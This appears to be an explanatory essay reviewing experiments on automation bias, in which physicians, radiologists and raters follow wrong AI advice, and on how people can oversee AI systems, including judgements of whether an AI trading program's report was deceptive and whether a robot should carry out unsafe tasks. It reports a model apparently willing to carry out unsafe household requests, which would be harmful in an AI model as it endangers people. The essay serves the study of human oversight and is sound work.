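Doctors are a demanding test because they have their own expertise and good reason to be careful. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the experimenters planted serious errors in three of the six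 suggestions.

Physicians with sound advice gave the right main diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, and those with partly faulty advice in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases where their advice was sound, they were right only about 62% of the time on the three where it was faulty. They also scored 14 percentage points lower on a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 20).

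The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from bad advice making physicians less accurate. If they would have got 75% of the cases right on their own, good advice raised their accuracy by about 15 points and bad advice lowered it by about 13. Most physicians apparently reached the right diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion, though some never looked at the suggestion.

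*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did worse. The 27 participants rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experimenters made up the suggestions, so the results measure trust in a supposed AI, not the performance of a real one.

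The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that looked at correct and incorrect AI advice separately. Incorrect advice often lowered accuracy, but in some of the studies people followed it less often than correct advice. Experts and self-confident users were harder to mislead.

Even people who see the right answer may not act on it. In a breast-imaging simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists sometimes categorized a case correctly although the AI's risk estimate was wrong. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. A code reviewer might notice that a lock expires too early but approve the change because an AI reviewer called it low risk.

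Doctors also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. Telling supervisors to trust AI less would therefore make some of their judgements worse.

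### How much two judges could gain from each other

To measure the harm from automation bias, a developer has to know how useful human judgement is when it is independent. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this on 3,957 questions with known answers. The questions resemble the work of supervising AI, such as deciding whether an AI's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. The participants were 416 people recruited online. Three of them answered each question in each condition, and the study treated their most common answer as the answer of a committee.

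The researchers use two measures:

Ω = the share of questions that the human gets right and the AI gets wrong

R = the share of questions that the human gets wrong and the AI gets right

They call Ω the opportunity, because on these questions the human could correct the AI. They call R the risk, because on those the human would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Without help, the committees and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared as follows.

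| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human right | 49.8% | 12.7% (Ω) | 62.5% |
| Human wrong | 15.5% (R) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect chooser, who always picked the right answer when either the AI or the humans had it, would score 65.3% + 12.7%, or 78.0%. That is Ω better than the AI and R better than the humans, so the gain over the better of the two is min(Ω, R), here 12.7 points. Any such gain is called complementarity, which means that a person and an AI together judge more accurately than the better of the two alone.

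The two sides already shared many mistakes. Both were wrong on 22% of questions, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on only 13% (0.375 × 0.347). The difference is presumably because some questions are hard for everyone.

People still complemented a model better than a second model did. On held-out questions, always picking the better answer from Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 74.9%, while always picking the better answer from the human committee and either model would have scored 78% or 79%. The committees added more even though they were less accurate overall than either model. This is some of the most direct evidence for the worry that an AI checker shares the mistakes of the AI it checks.

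People mostly corrected Sonnet for being too permissive on one set of household tasks and too suspicious in a test about insider trading. On the household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused only two that people would have carried out. In the insider trading test, people correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, but they missed four deceptive reports that Sonnet caught.

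### What happened when people got help

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of AI help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. Raters saw the answers in random order, without seeing the model's confidence. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it had high confidence in, and left the rest to the rater.

Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with the candidate answers and to 64.5% with the split questions. But these averages combine two large changes in opposite directions.

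| Kind of help | Human accuracy where the AI was wrong, without and with help | Change where the AI was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 36.7% and 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Split questions from Gemini | 36.2% and 21.8% | +11.5 points |

With the candidate answers, people corrected Sonnet on about 7.1% of all questions (20.6% of the 34.7% it got wrong), compared with 12.7% before. Someone who always chose correctly between the person's answer and Sonnet's would then score 72.4% instead of 78.0%. So this kind of help removed nearly half of the corrections before anyone had to choose between the answers.

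Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much AI helps a rater, because a rater who copied Sonnet every time would improve from 62.5% to 65.3% without ever correcting Sonnet's mistakes.

Raters often chose a wrong answer even when the right one was on the screen. When Sonnet's top choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time in the deception test and 16% of the time in a test about which reply a user preferred. They couldn't see which candidate was Sonnet's top choice, so they probably found the reasons given for it more convincing.

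One question was whether a trading program's report to its manager was deceptive. The program had bought shares after receiving a tip from an insider, and its report mentioned the tip. All three raters who worked without help correctly said the report was not deceptive. The three who saw the AI's candidate answers all said it was, but with less confidence than the unaided raters, so they seem to have followed the AI despite doubting it.

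Splitting questions into smaller ones had a different weakness. In a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself, so raters mostly reviewed its work. The method could even produce mistakes that the AI hadn't made. Gemini had the right answer to a puzzle about a Danish film director, but the screen showed raters only the smaller questions. Three raters each started from a different filled-in fact, and each arrived at a different wrong director.

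Both methods of help raised accuracy on questions about bias and fairness by more than 30 points. But on detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, where a miss does the most harm, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with split questions.

These comparisons are observational. The researchers recruited people for each condition in separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. The helpers also had no web search, while the models they were compared with could search on two of the factual tests. On those tests, raters saw weaker advice than the AI's official answer, which may help explain why candidate answers cut accuracy by 26 points on one of them. The fall in corrections is large and similar for both methods, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but its exact size is uncertain.

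### Choosing between two answers

A developer could instead collect the human and AI answers separately and choose between them afterwards. But one side is usually more accurate, so the rule for choosing has to do better than always taking that side's answer. In the first table, exactly one side is right on 28.2% of questions, and the AI is right on 55% of those (15.5/28.2). A rule would have to pick the right side on more than 55% of those questions to beat always taking the AI's answer.

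Shi and colleagues tested several rules for combining human and AI answers. One uses the answer of whichever side is more confident. Another uses the human's answer when the AI's confidence falls below a set level, and a third predicts from both confidence scores how likely each side is to be right. They tried 260 combinations of test, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the combined answers scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, human or AI.

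Some combinations did gain a little. With Sonnet and unaided committees, a rule that chose the answer from whichever side agreed more internally scored 67.9% on the test questions, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored 79.1%.

A model's stated confidence is too weak a guide to whether its answer is right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right answer had the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For Gemini the figure was 68%. Models also make some mistakes consistently. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times often enough to block 39 correct human refusals.

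### A fact-checking task where the combination worked

Jain and colleagues got a better result using an AI's confidence, on a single well-defined task. Their raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The fact-checking assistant described earlier judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on 60.5% and people on 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain over the AI alone was only 1.6 points because those sentences made up just 15% of the total. The researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the results, which slightly inflates the combined accuracy, but a range of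 other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

They then gave each of nine groups of raters a different form of help with the hard sentences, while a tenth group worked unaided. Only one form clearly improved overall accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. It showed raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict.

These raters scored 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, about the same as the unaided raters' 61.5%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored up to 86% when the AI was right but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so they had no clear overall advantage.

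Quotations probably help because a rater can use them even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. For example, an AI may find the page that gives a bridge's opening date but confuse the opening of the road with that of the railway. A rater who sees only the page can still read it correctly.

The combined system reached 91.3% with majority votes from raters who saw this evidence, up from 89.3% with unaided votes. Practice may explain part of the rise, because the unaided votes came from an earlier round. In a later round, more practised raters brought the combined system to 90.3% without help. By then the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters worse. An employer who finds a form of help that works will therefore have to retest it as the staff improve.

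### Do debates and critiques protect the judge?

Debate ought to counteract anchoring, because the judge hears a case for each answer, but experiments with human judges have given mixed results. In 2022, a single round of arguments didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for one answer. Debate seemed to help mainly when the debaters knew something the judge didn't, such as the text under discussion. CriticGPT, a 2024 model that points out bugs in code, helped people find more bugs, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

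The comparison with consultancy made debate look better than it might in practice. Experimenters usually had the adviser argue for the right answer only half of the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 50%. A judge who always agreed with a real AI system that is right 75% of the time would score 75%, so debate would have a higher score to beat.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people against this higher bar. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and could question a chatbot whose initial answer was right 75% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the chatbot's initial answers.

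Half of the participants also read the AI's arguments for both answers before the conversation, which resembles a one-round debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the researchers found no clear overall benefit. But when the AI's initial answer was wrong, those who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. A 2024 experiment with AI judges did find a similar pattern.

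The second study gave people better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. They first saw an AI's answer, and half of them also got a list of things to look up, written by the same AI. The list didn't help. Those who had it scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of its suggestions useful.

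Participants also became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong and even when they could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any part of the argument. Someone could confirm nine true statements in a legal argument without checking the tenth, which is false.

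Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also scored 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few to reliably estimate the average effect of AI advice, but the result suggests that the advice had no obvious benefit beyond that of 20 minutes of searching.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a model did better than both the model alone and unaided people. On factual questions, people who got the answer right sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who got it wrong sent 5.6. If careful questioning had exposed the model's errors, one might expect the people who got the answer right to have sent more messages.

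A simpler strategy could explain the success. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring about 48. A model gets 70 right, spread evenly over the questions. If the person answers the 30 they know and copies the model on the other 70, they get 79 right without evaluating any arguments. If the model's 70 correct answers include all 30 that the person knows, this strategy scores only 70, the same as the model alone. However, hard questions may lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, so the message counts don't prove that people used this strategy. On a reading test in the same experiment, the number of messages made no difference.

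In 72 conversations in Recchia and colleagues' studies, participants got the answer right although the chatbot's initial answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. The models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. Stronger models should contradict themselves less, so this method of catching errors may have become less useful. But they also make fewer errors on questions like these, and nobody has shown which change matters more.

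More recent tests of two-sided arguments are no more encouraging. One form of help that Jain and colleagues tested was a one-round debate, in which raters read one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. These raters did about as well as unaided raters, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, and may have ignored the arguments. Shi and colleagues also gave reasons for each candidate answer they showed, but seeing the answers and reasons made people worse at correcting the AI.

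Differences between the comparison groups help reconcile these results. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the comparison group had also talked to the AI, while in the other two studies it saw no AI. Hearing both sides may well be safer than hearing one, but no better than forming an opinion without hearing either. None of these tests let the AI systems answer each other over several rounds, so they don't show whether a full debate would do better.

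### Why the results differ

People add most when they are better than the AI on the cases they judge. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they did better than either alone when people were the better judges, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was. Jain and colleagues used a confidence score suited to their task to find cases where people were better than the AI. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, needed rules that worked across eight tests, including some not used to develop them.

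The order of information may matter as much as the amount. Both the freelancers and the fact-checkers could search the web, but the freelancers saw the AI's conclusion before they started, while the fact-checkers who did best never saw it. No experiment has tested the effect of this difference alone, and the two groups also had different questions and models.

There is also a good argument that following the AI is often sensible rather than a bias. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a supervisor on 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 23% of questions, and the AI is right in 83% of those cases, so a supervisor who wants to be right as often as possible should defer to the AI when they disagree.

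But this supervisor can correct the AI only in the remaining disagreements, which make up 4% of all questions. If the supervisor defers to the AI before recording an opinion, those corrections are lost and nobody else can investigate the disagreements. The supervisor's first opinion is therefore worth recording even when it shouldn't decide the outcome.

### Let people judge before they see the AI's answer

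The most direct way to keep that opinion is to ask for it before showing the AI's recommendation. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this on trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group of 80 chose before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise their choice, while another 80 saw the recommendation first.

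In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished every task. The misleading recommendation called the pupil disengaged and advised the teacher to call on pupils at random. Given misleading recommendations like this one, people who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer. If 40% of the people who didn't judge first were right, about 56% of those who did would be right.

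When the recommendations were good, the people who judged first did slightly worse (odds ratio 0.82), though this could easily be chance. The possible loss still matters because half of the recommendations in this experiment were misleading, far more than in most real tools. If the loss is real, it would lower accuracy from, say, 70% to 66% whenever the advice is good. Judging first would then improve average accuracy only if more than about one recommendation in five was wrong. With a more reliable AI, the value of judging first depends on the disagreements it reveals and how much harm a missed error does.

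People and AI should each form their judgements independently of the other. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which some clinicians gave their own assessment before an AI offered a second opinion. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case before considering the clinician's view, but they saw signs that its analysis wasn't independent of that view. An instruction in a prompt is therefore a weak safeguard, and it would be safer to withhold the person's answer until the AI has finished its own.

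Even then, the person may shape the AI's answer by choosing what to give it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* cites an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the operator. Similarly, a reviewer who pastes only the file they suspect into an AI checker could pass on their own mistake about where the fault is.

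### Evidence first, then the verdict

For the payment code described earlier, an AI helper could first show the reviewer the line that sets the lock's time limit and the record of how long the bank takes to reply. The reviewer would decide whether a customer could pay twice before seeing the AI's answer. This form of help worked for Jain and colleagues, although they tested it on single sentences, not code.

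Because the AI still chooses the evidence, the reviewer needs access to the rest of the project and enough time to use it.

An independent warning may help when people have to see the AI's verdict. In the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, averaged across three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

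The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one worked. The traffic light is also AI output, so if all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could make a physician more confident in the wrong answer.

### Score help on the cases the AI gets wrong

Developers should test any form of AI help on cases where the AI is wrong, because overall accuracy can rise even while people stop correcting its mistakes. The thyroid review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Suppose the AI gets 100 cases wrong, and reviewers are right on 40 of them before seeing its answer but only 25 afterwards. If 17 decisions changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, the developer can read those 17 cases to see what misled people.

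Wrong AI answers become scarcer as AI improves. To detect a fall as large as the one Shi and colleagues found, from about 37% to 21%, a developer needs roughly 120 wrong answers in each group. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, that takes about 2,400 ordinary cases per group. Planting errors would make the test much quicker.

Asking for a first judgement on every case may also take too much time. A quicker method is to hide the AI's verdict on a random tenth of cases and compare the results with those from the rest. A team that reviews 2,000 cases a week would then collect about ten unaided judgements of wrong AI answers each week and reach 120 in about three months.
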